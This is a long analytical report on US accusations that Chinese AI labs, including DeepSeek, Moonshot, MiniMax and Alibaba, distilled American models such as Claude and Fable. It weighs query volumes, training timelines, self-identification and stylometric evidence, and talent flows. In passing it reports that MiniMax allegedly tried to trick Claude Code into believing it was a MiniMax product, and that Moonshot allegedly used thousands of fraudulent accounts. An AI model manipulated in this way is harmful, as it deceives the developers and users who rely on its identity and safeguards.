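The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of the six companies' AI development, not just a supplement. They cite the scale and sophistication of the collecting as their reason. Scale shows that the companies wanted the answers, but not how much the answers improved their models.

The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that this does not mean the government directed them. Awareness was also a modest claim by September 2026, since Beijing had at least heard the accusation from Washington by then. US Commerce Department officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that July, according to the Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

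The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. The figure does leave out data costs, but buying answers from an American model is cheap. At Claude Sonnet's list price of $15 per million output tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, less than 3 percent of $5.6 million. The objection is stronger if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have paid to create equally good data itself, but nobody has published an estimate of that.

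### How large are the alleged volumes?

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, so any estimate of the amount of text requires an assumption about the length of each exchange. A short question and answer might contain 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words. A long chain of thought, or one step of a programming task with the relevant code attached, might contain 10,000. The table compares the resulting estimates with the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 and the roughly 800,000 examples it used to post-train R1.

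| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 1,000 per exchange | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange | Larger total as share of V3's pre-training text | Exchanges compared with R1's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.01% | 0.2 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 0.2% | 4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 13 billion | 130 billion | 0.9% | 16 times |
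| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 28.8 billion | 288 billion | 1.9% | 36 times |

Nathan Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together implies longer exchanges, about 9,000 to 24,000 tokens each. Even at 24,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's total would be under 5 percent of V3's pre-training text. Claude's answers therefore can't have replaced the large text collections that taught these models language and facts.

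Three of the four volumes are large compared with post-training data. The last column overstates them somewhat, because a programming task can take many exchanges and yield only one example. At 50 exchanges per task, MiniMax would still have had a substantial collection of 260,000 examples, about a third of R1's total, before discarding the bad ones.

Anthropic alleges a much smaller volume for DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges, and doesn't say when they took place, so nobody can match them to a particular model. They could have been enough for a narrow purpose, since Hu and colleagues needed only 920 of R1's answers to teach an Alibaba model to reason at length. But once DeepSeek had R1, it could generate such answers itself, and Claude's would have mattered mainly where Claude was better, as in programming with tools.

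### Chinese papers and documents

Chinese developers and researchers have published some of the evidence themselves. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported in November 2026 that distillation had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. The Straits Times lists several examples, including the Shanghai Jiao Tong experiment with o1 and the Alibaba paper on using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to train smaller Qwen models. Chinese companies have also written software to automate distillation, and specialist workers prepare the resulting material for training.

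A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query. An American model answers a difficult question once, and the Chinese team saves the answer and keeps training on it.

These records are harder to dismiss than the American accusations, since the researchers had no reason to invent a dependence on OpenAI, but the records also show less. The projects described in most detail trained small or specialized models, and a paper by Alibaba employees doesn't reveal what Alibaba used for its best model. The number of documents also doesn't measure the number of campaigns, since many of the documents concern distillation in general, which a company can do with its own model.

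In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that supports distillation, but Reuters found no government document telling companies to distil American models. One person familiar with the discussions said Chinese developers had asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organized collection begins, which they would have had little reason to do if the government were running the campaigns.

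When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that V3, the model on which it built R1, had been trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added any such text to V3's pre-training data.

This reply is consistent with the R1-Zero experiment, in which the model learned to reason without examples to imitate. But it covers only OpenAI's models and R1 as DeepSeek first described it, not Anthropic's allegations or anything DeepSeek has trained since.

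### Models that call themselves ChatGPT or Claude

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. In one informal trial, it did so five times out of eight. Some Chinese models similarly call themselves Claude. According to Lambert, this is because their developers trained them to predict the text of Claude's answers, which included the name.

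A model's answer that it is ChatGPT or Claude can also have an innocent explanation. Unless its developer has trained it to give a particular name, a language model asked what it is produces the most likely reply based on its training text, and by 2024 the web was full of conversations in which a chatbot gave its name as ChatGPT. References to Claude have multiplied too, partly because Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, credits Claude by default in the notes attached to software changes.

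American models have also misidentified themselves. In December 2023, Google's Gemini sometimes claimed to be the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot when users wrote to it in Chinese. Few people concluded that Google had built Gemini from Baidu's outputs. The same month, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, refused a request by citing OpenAI's policies. An xAI engineer said the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT's answers from the web. Engadget notes that Musk has since admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI models. He may have been talking about later models, and an innocent explanation can be plausible even for a company that does distil its rivals' models.

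A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on a rival model's outputs, because a developer can delete or replace the rival's name before training. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. If that worked, training on Claude Code's answers would not have taught a model to call itself Claude.

### Similar writing styles

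Researchers have also compared how models write. Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, trained a program on texts from four families of models and reported in March 2025 that it attributed 74 percent of R1's texts to OpenAI. The same program found almost no resemblance between Phi-4, a Microsoft model, and any of the four families, even though Microsoft had openly used GPT-4 to create much of Phi-4's training material. Because the program missed this known case, its result for R1 is weak evidence that R1 was trained on OpenAI outputs.

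In another study from early 2025, researchers in China measured how closely models' answers resembled GPT-4o's and how easily the models could be led to give a false identity. They concluded that most well-known models showed strong signs of distillation, except Claude, Gemini and Doubao. ByteDance makes Doubao, so by this measure at least one leading Chinese developer looked as independent of OpenAI as Anthropic and Google did.

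Models can resemble each other without one having learned from the other. Developers train them on much the same web pages and some of the same public collections of questions and answers, and the people who rate their replies tend to prefer the same polite, well-organized style. A change between two versions of one model is more informative, since most of these influences stay constant. After DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, Sam Paech, an Australian developer, noticed that its word choice had become less like that of OpenAI's models and more like Gemini's. He suspected that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's.

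Fifteen months later, the American agencies included preview versions of Gemini 2.5 in their list for DeepSeek. The timing is plausible, since Google had released the first of these previews a few weeks before DeepSeek's update. This is the closest that outside tests and official claims come to agreeing, but the agencies could have read about Paech's finding, and neither he nor they have published proof of what DeepSeek trained on.

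### The accusers' interests

Anthropic has a policy interest in the accusations. It supports American controls on chip exports, which critics call ineffective because Chinese models keep improving. Anthropic argues in its report that this progress depends in significant part on capabilities taken from American models, and that the controls work better than they appear to. It also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Training on Claude's answers does require them, but a laboratory can collect the answers without them because it doesn't run Claude on its own hardware.

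The commercial interest is just as plain, because limits on distillation would hurt the cheaper competitors to Claude and GPT that Chinese developers sell. In Fortune, Osmonbekov (2026) connects the dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's coming stock-market listing and to whether a frontier laboratory can defend its lead. She also notes that existing export controls do not cover distillation, so Anthropic needs new action from the government. But the listing also gives Anthropic a reason for restraint, because when it announces that rivals can copy Claude's abilities through ordinary accounts, it tells investors that its main asset is hard to protect.

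OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have shared information about distillation since at least April 2026, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). Sharing information lets them compare suspicious accounts, which improves their chances of detecting distillation. It also means that similar statements from the three companies may rest on the same evidence.

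American officials use the allegation to argue that China can only follow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on the day the agencies published their findings that Chinese companies distil American models and "can never get ahead of us" (quoted in ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). He had raised the possibility of sanctions in July. CNAS (2026), an American think-tank, says distillation helps make China "an even faster follower" and treats this as a national security threat. These interests don't make the server records false, but they are a reason for someone else to examine them.

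### China's replies

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations from the start. The embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, described the agencies' publication as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to its own technological strength and called for more cooperation.

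The Commerce Ministry gave the longest reply, on 9 September, which National Law Review (2026) has published in translation. It makes several separate points:

- The accusation of "industrial-scale" distillation has no basis in fact or law.
- Distillation is a neutral method by which models everywhere learn from each other, and it helps developing countries and the public benefit from AI.
- American companies' own reports show that they extensively distil Chinese models, which China shares openly, so Washington is applying a double standard.
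- Some American companies abuse their position by putting broad geographical restrictions and other unfair terms in their user agreements.
- Washington is using its security agencies to serve private companies, suppress competition and preserve an American monopoly on computing power.
- China is willing to discuss AI with the United States on equal terms, but will take countermeasures if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

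The ministry addresses none of the figures, accounts or models the Americans listed. Much of its reply would make sense even if the allegations were accurate, since it defends distillation as normal and objects to the terms that forbid it. In Chengdu in July, Chinese officials also called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters, but they made no concrete commitments.

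On 27 July, the ministry first accused American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Its September reply named no companies. The accusation is correct for some American companies. Nvidia, for example, openly used answers from DeepSeek's R1 to train its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models in 2025. There is no comparable public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has done this.

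Fudan University offers Cursor's Composer 2 as another example, but Cursor built that model on Kimi K2.5's published weights, not its outputs. A Cursor employee said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to produce the final model. Outside developers had discovered the connection from a Kimi label in responses from Cursor's service.

Nvidia also had permission, because DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their outputs to build competing models, so the double standard the ministry complains of is partly a difference in what the developers allow. The ministry might reply that American companies also trained on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

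Whether a developer had permission to train on another's outputs matters legally and morally, but it doesn't change whether the developer depends on the other. If MiniMax used Claude to train its models to write software, it needed Claude or another model as good. By the same logic, Nvidia's reasoning models depend partly on DeepSeek. The six accused companies could show how much they relied on American models by publishing where their post-training data came from. The Next Web reported that none of them answered requests for comment on the agencies' findings.

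## Was Kimi K3 built on Claude Fable 5?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, Anthropic's newest model, to develop K3, but he published no evidence. The accusation is easier to test than most because it involves one student model, one teacher model and a short period.

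According to *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, Kratsios also said Moonshot had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between several ways of reaching American models. He said the company had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls restrict, and had used such chips in Thailand.

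Neither Moonshot nor Anthropic commented at first, but Moonshot later denied the accusation. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations instead. China's Commerce Ministry countered on 27 July that American companies distil Chinese models, and in September it called the wider accusations baseless.

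### How long did Moonshot have?

According to ASCII's Japanese report *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026), sceptics argued that there had been too little time to build K3 on Fable, because Fable had been public only since 1 July, 15 days before K3 came out.

But 1 July was the date Fable 5 returned. Anthropic launched it on 9 June, and the US government soon withdrew it for about 18 days over security concerns. If access came back on 1 July, the suspension began around 13 June. That fits Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* (2026), which put the withdrawal a month before K3's launch.

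| Period in 2026 | Could customers use Fable 5? | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June to about 13 June | Yes | About 4 days |
| About 13 June to 1 July | No | About 18 days |
| 1 July to 16 July | Yes | 15 days |
| 16 July to 27 July | Yes, but K3 was already in use | 11 days |

Moonshot could therefore have had access to Claude Fable 5 for about 19 days before it released K3. The last row matters only if Moonshot changed the model between the launch and 27 July, when it published the weights. The first rankings and tests used the launch version.

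Nineteen days is long enough to collect a lot of text. In September Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). At that rate, about 250,000 a day, 19 days would yield about 4.75 million exchanges, several times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to post-train R1. This is an upper limit because it assumes all the traffic went to Fable, and most of it probably didn't.

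Training a model on Fable's answers takes longer than collecting them, and how much longer depends on the stage of training. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports, citing Moonshot's technical report, that K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Moonshot could not have done all the pre-training and post-training for a model that size between 9 June and 16 July. So K3's basic knowledge of language, facts and code can't have come from Fable. Some of it may have come from older Claude models, whose answers are common on the web.

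Third-party notes on the technical report, published on Hugging Face as *Kimi K3*, list three main steps in post-training. Moonshot first trained the model on worked examples. It then used reinforcement learning to make nine expert versions, each for a particular domain and level of effort, and finally distilled the experts into one model.

In the last step, Moonshot used on-policy distillation with its own models as the teachers. This method requires the teacher's output probabilities, which Anthropic doesn't reveal for Claude, so Fable can't have been one of the teachers.

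Fable's answers would have fitted most naturally into the first step, as worked examples, but Moonshot would have needed to collect them early enough to leave time for the other two steps. Answers collected during the four days in June would have left almost five weeks before the launch. Answers from July would have left two weeks at most, and less if Moonshot stopped training some days before the launch to test the model. Nathan Lambert thinks that, in general, most of the benefit of distillation comes early in post-training, which would also make the June answers more valuable.

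Four days was too short to build K3 on Fable from the ground up, but Moonshot could still have used Fable in July to help finish K3, by having it grade answers or write new tasks for reinforcement learning. If Anthropic is right, Moonshot already had thousands of accounts sending requests to other Claude models, and it could have switched them to Fable quickly. Anthropic said in February that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day.

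### Strong at web pages, weak at exploits

K3's test results were uneven. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in blind comparisons by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3's front-end code, which controls what users see on a web page, to that of every leading American model. K3 was far behind on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also did badly on ExploitBench, which the British and American governments used in a joint test. This benchmark measures whether a model can develop a complete working attack from a software vulnerability it is given, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

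| Test | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | 1st | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked lower |
| SWE-Marathon, programming (Moonshot's figures) | 42.0% | Fable 5: 35.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks (Moonshot's figures) | 88.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8% |
| Artificial Analysis index of many tests | 57.1 | Fable 5: 59.9; Claude Opus 4.8: 55.7 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 39% | Some near 90% |
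| ExploitBench | 32.2% | 76.2% |

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that the gaps in mathematics and cybersecurity could be a sign of distillation, because a student model does better on the kinds of task for which it has the teacher's answers. Exploits fit this explanation particularly well, since Anthropic's safeguards greatly reduce Fable's ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, and a company copying Fable would therefore have collected few good examples.

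The mathematics result fits less well. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, the American agencies say Moonshot wanted abilities from American models including multi-step reasoning, programming and data analysis. Better reasoning should have helped K3 with mathematics too, though perhaps not with research-level problems.

Moonshot's choice of training tasks could produce the same pattern without any distillation. Moonshot had to decide which domains to train expert versions for and how much computing power to give each. Many paying customers want web pages and working software, and few want proofs of research-level theorems. A company with limited chips might well put most of its reinforcement learning into programming and very little into exploits.

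The high scores are ambiguous too. K3 beat Fable on SWE-Marathon, which imitation alone would not normally achieve, although Moonshot reported the figures itself. The Arena ranking is weaker evidence of original work because people vote for the result they prefer, and Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that human raters were easily impressed by models that had copied little more than ChatGPT's style. In its announcement, quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

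K3's size could also explain its general strength. Larger models tend to do better across many subjects if they have enough training text, and K3 was the largest open-weight model yet. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts its 2.8 trillion parameters at the upper end of the plausible range for Claude Opus and thinks its size explains many of its gains. He also notes that K3's published scores all come from its maximum effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol in similar tests.

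Mowshowitz still believes Moonshot distilled Claude, "likely largely from Fable", but calls this "nothing close to the whole story". After allowing for K3's tendency to do better on benchmarks than in practical use, he isn't sure K3 is much better than he would expect from a Kimi model of its size. He wrote this soon after the launch, when few people had been able to try K3, and warned that he was less certain than usual.

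### Does K3 write like Claude?

Soon after the launch, a screenshot circulated in which K3 introduced itself as Claude, made by Anthropic. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is better evidence than a single screenshot, which could be a fluke. But Claude's name is common on the web, so K3 could have picked it up there, and the answers don't show which Claude model, if any, K3 learned from.

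In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had silently forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and displayed the replies as Kimi's own. Greenblatt did his analysis before Moonshot published the weights, so he must have used a version that ran on somebody else's servers. If Moonshot was forwarding requests at the time, some of the answers that identified the model as Claude may actually have come from Claude. Nobody has shown that this happened, but anyone with enough hardware can now check by repeating the test on the downloaded model.

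In November, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) published a more careful study of K3's writing, *Frontier models need only one text*. They had 34 models write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces, 25 of each. They then showed other models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without giving a list of candidates. The three best detectors, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, each attributed at least 89 percent of K3's texts to Claude.

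A detector that doesn't recognize a text might guess a famous name, so Desai and colleagues looked at the reasons the detectors gave. For most Chinese models that the detectors mistook for Claude, they cited few of Claude's distinctive habits, so they were probably guessing. K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three detectors cited the same dry wit in K3's texts as in Claude's. Opus 5.5 also cited endings that return to the opening, and Argon cited dashes with spaces around them. The detectors found these habits far less often in earlier Kimi models.

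The comparison with those earlier models is the strongest part of the study. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93 percent of Kimi K2.5's texts and 77 percent of K2.6's to Moonshot, but it attributed almost all of K3's to Claude. Moonshot's training evidently changed between K2.6 and K3, and much heavier use of Claude's answers would explain it.

The resemblance to Claude need not have come from Fable's answers, though. Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed about nine tenths of texts by the much older Kimi K2 to Claude, although they identified fewer of Claude's habits in them. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) used a trained classifier that chooses between GPT, Claude and Gemini, and it assigned 85 percent of K2.6's texts to Claude. The classifier had done well on an Alibaba model that someone had openly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, assigning 93 percent of its texts to Claude. Moonshot released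 K2.6 before Anthropic released Fable 5, so any Claude influence on K2.6 must have come from older models.

These methods also can't distinguish Fable from other Claude models. Fable 5.2 almost always recognized texts from Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models, but it identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts written by models from 2026. If Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude Opus 4.8 and never used Fable, the detection results might have been the same.

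### Fable, or just Claude?

The American agencies repeated the accusation on 8 September. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* reports that they accuse Moonshot of extracting data from Fable 5 to train K3 and from GPT-4o to train K2. CyberScoop reports that they listed 18 American models and millions of queries for K2 and K3 together. CyberScoop gives no separate number for Fable, so readers can't tell whether Fable was a major source or one of many.

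Two days later Anthropic published its own account, which mostly concerns other Claude models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period. Most went to Opus, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. The introduction to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that only one of the report's misuse cases, a distillation case, involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, but doesn't name the laboratory. Moonshot is the obvious candidate after Kratsios's statement, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of distillation in the report.

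If Anthropic's records are accurate, Moonshot relied heavily on Claude in the months before K3. The main evidence that it used Fable in particular is the government's claim. That claim is plausible because Moonshot had the time and apparently the accounts, and a company collecting Claude's answers on that scale was unlikely to ignore the best Claude model available.

Without Fable, K3 would probably have been released at about the same time, perhaps with weaker programming. Moonshot would still have had the same pre-trained model, its own architecture and nine expert versions to train. It could also have collected more answers from OpenAI's models or from Opus 4.8, which scores only 1.4 points below K3 on the Artificial Analysis index. It is harder to say the same of a K3 developed without any Claude model, because the signs of Claude's influence on Moonshot date from before June.

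Moonshot's technical report doesn't settle whether K3 was built on Fable. The company published K3's weights and some of its training software, but Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot released its method for collecting training data but not the data itself. Outsiders therefore can't search the data for Fable's answers.

Both companies could provide better evidence. Anthropic could publish the number of Moonshot's requests that went to Fable 5 on each day, which would show whether Moonshot got the answers early enough to use them as worked examples. Moonshot presumably has saved copies of K3 from early June. If a copy from before 9 June already performed about as well as the finished model, Fable can't have contributed much. If K3 improved sharply afterwards, Moonshot would have to repeat the later training without Fable's answers to separate their effect from that of its own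 reinforcement learning.

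## Where did the researchers at Chinese laboratories learn to build these models?

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, learned to build language models in the United States years before his company could have taken anything from Claude. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, before Anthropic existed. Careers like his tie Chinese AI closely to American AI, but they show dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic only if the person learned something at one of those companies that it had not published.

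An American degree gives a researcher skills, contacts and a good knowledge of the literature, but few secrets, because universities publish most of what they discover. A job at a technology company such as Intel or Apple can also teach confidential engineering methods, but not how OpenAI trains GPT. Only people who have worked at a frontier laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, can take its unpublished methods to a new employer, and they know only that laboratory's methods up to the day they left.

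### DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), from the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, is the most detailed study of a Chinese laboratory's staff. It covers the 223 researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers, from the company's first language model to R1. Zegart and Johnston looked them up in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, which had profiles for 211 of them and listed institutions for 201.

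| Career up to early 2025 | Authors | Share of 201 |
|---|---|---|
| Only at Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| Abroad, but never in the United States | 41 | 20% |
| One year in the United States | 31 | 15% |
| Two to four years in the United States | 9 | 4% |
| Five years or more in the United States | 9 | 4% |

Some of the careers in Zegart and Johnston's study almost certainly belong to other people with the same names. According to the study, Zhenda Xie, who worked on all five papers, spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the optics society Optica. But the website College Towns, which traced the education of DeepSeek's researchers, lists a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China and a doctorate from Tsinghua. Zegart and Johnston also describe DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United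 States, whereas CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* mentions only Zhejiang University and his Chinese hedge fund. Other authors supposedly had posts at Pfizer and at a children's hospital in Boston.

Mix-ups like these mostly add foreign experience that the DeepSeek author never had, so the true share with American experience is probably below the study's 24 percent. They may also explain why the authors with American affiliations looked the most accomplished, with about twice as many citations as the average author. When OpenAlex merges two people into one profile, the profile gains the second person's citations along with their institutions.

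The catalogue can also miss experience, because it takes careers from the affiliations listed on publications and so omits any job in which a person published nothing. The study's list of American institutions includes Google, with one author, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. That could mean that nobody came from those two companies, or that people who worked there didn't publish while they did.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, which added DeepSeek's papers on V3.2 and V4 and brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known institutions, 145, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole careers in China, and 80 had some American affiliation. Thirty-one people worked on all seven papers. They should be the same 31 who worked on all five papers in the first study, since anyone who worked on all seven also worked on the first five. But 14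 of the 31 had careers entirely in China in the first study, and only ten did in the update. A few may have taken foreign posts in the meantime, but it is more likely that OpenAlex's records changed.

Sources other than OpenAlex also support the finding that most of DeepSeek's staff trained in China. College Towns found that every core contributor to R1 whose education it could trace had studied in China from their first degree onwards, though one had also been a visiting student at Stanford. Many of DeepSeek's staff came through laboratories at Tsinghua and Peking University, according to a specialist quoted in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*. Training in China can still involve an American company, as it did for Xie, who was an intern at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing.

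### The researchers who came from American laboratories

For other Chinese developers, the public evidence consists mostly of individual careers, which are unusual because most Chinese researchers who go to the United States stay there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers accepted that year by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 still worked at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. Five of the ten became professors, but two, including Yang, founded companies, and two took senior posts at large technology companies.

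| Researcher | American experience | Chinese employer |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin | Carnegie Mellon doctorate (2019), internships at Google and Meta | Moonshot, which he founded in 2023 |
| Wu Yonghui | Google from 2008, Google DeepMind from 2023 | ByteDance, from February 2025 |
| Yao Shunyu | Princeton doctorate, OpenAI from June 2024 to September 2025 | Tencent, from late 2025 |
| Tian Yonglong | MIT doctorate, Google DeepMind until May 2024, OpenAI from October 2024 | Tencent, by July 2026 |

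Yang's American work is mostly public. The journalist Zijing Wu notes in *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* that he co-wrote the Transformer-XL paper while at Carnegie Mellon. Earlier transformers read a long text in segments and lost what they had computed for one when they moved to the next. Transformer-XL let the model reuse it. Yang's interest in long texts may well have shaped Moonshot's early focus on them, but any reader of the paper could have had the same idea. He left the United States a year before OpenAI published GPT-3, so he can't have brought home the methods behind ChatGPT or Claude. He also trained in China, at Tsinghua, where he was a student of Tang Jie, a professor there since 2006 who later co-founded Z.ai.

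Wu Yonghui is the most senior of the four. According to Osawa and Victor's *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*, he was a vice-president at Google DeepMind and one of the key researchers in charge of the Gemini models. Yicai Global's *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui* says that ByteDance put him in charge of basic research at Seed, its AI division, and that several team leaders began reporting to him. He did not need to move to China for the job, since Tech Buzz China's *WU Yonghui (吴永辉)* (2026) places him in San Jose, California. Wu probably knew a great deal about Gemini that Google had never published, and he may have brought some of that knowledge to ByteDance, but he has never worked for OpenAI or Anthropic.

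Yao Shunyu is the clearest link to OpenAI. Tencent named him chief AI scientist in December 2025 and put him in charge of its language models and the computing systems behind them, according to Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). At OpenAI he had worked on agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks, and helped launch Operator and Deep Research. OpenAI has published little about how it trained either one, but Yao had already published his best-known idea, ReAct, as a doctoral student in 2022. In ReAct, a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and taking an action, such as a search.

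Tian joined the same department at Tencent to work on models that handle images and text together, according to a company source cited in *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says* (Zheng, 2026). Alibaba has also reportedly hired Hao Zhou, a Google DeepMind researcher, for its Qwen team.

DeepSeek has recruited differently. In May 2026, it hired a former engineer from the trading firm Jane Street to help build the software that turns a model into an agent (Chow, 2026, *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team*).

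Researchers also take knowledge from one Chinese laboratory to another. In April 2026 ByteDance reportedly hired Guo Daya, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) relays an estimate that he could earn 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year. Others go to the United States. *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (TMTPost, 2025) reports that Qiao Siyuan followed Wu from Google DeepMind to ByteDance in early 2025 and had left for Meta by November. In October 2026 Nathan Chen, a 17-year-old who had worked on making the Kimi models cheaper to run, announced that he was leaving Moonshot for the United States. *Chinese teen AI prodigy Nathan Chen said to be joining US start-up* (The Korea Times, 2026) names his likely employer as Discovery Loop, co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, but neither side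 has confirmed it.

### What a person can carry that a paper cannot

Tacit knowledge is what people know from experience but have not written down, and often could not fully write down. The sociologist Harry Collins studied it in the early 1970s by following British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who had already built one. Language models are easier to copy than lasers, because code and weights can be downloaded and run, and other groups have reproduced much of R1-Zero's method from DeepSeek's paper. Even so, a former employee of a frontier laboratory could bring at least three things that the laboratory's papers leave out.

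The simplest knowledge for a recruit to bring is which experiments failed. Suppose a team has four possible ways of training a model to use a web browser, and testing each takes a thousand chips for a month. A recruit who has seen three of them fail elsewhere can save the team three months of work on those chips without revealing any formulas. Researchers rarely publish failures in enough detail for others to avoid repeating them.

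Engineering practice is harder to pass on in a sentence. During a training run on thousands of chips, machines break and the model's error sometimes jumps. Engineers then have to decide whether to wait, change a setting or return to a saved copy of the model. An engineer who has worked on several such runs will recognize trouble sooner, but engineers can also get this experience in China. DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier copy while training V3, and there is no public sign that anyone from OpenAI or Anthropic was on the team.

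The most valuable thing a recruit brings may be judgement about which research directions deserve computing power. Before o1 came out, a senior recruit from OpenAI could have told Moonshot not to shelve its early work on long chains of thought. But insiders sometimes give such advice in public. In April 2025, while still at OpenAI, Yao wrote on his blog that AI had reached half-time, and that after years of inventing better methods, the field should concentrate on using them to solve real problems. Tencent, which later hired him, and its competitors could all read the post.

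This knowledge also goes out of date. A list of what failed at OpenAI in the summer of 2025 becomes less useful once the models, chips and training methods change.

### How to test whether a hire mattered

Comparing a company's methods before and after a researcher joins can suggest whether the researcher brought techniques from a former employer. Published reports and open weights show many of the company's choices, such as the optimizer, the attention design and the way it rewards answers. If several of these change after the hire and resemble the former employer's secret methods, the researcher probably brought them. The former employer can check the resemblance, but outsiders usually can't.

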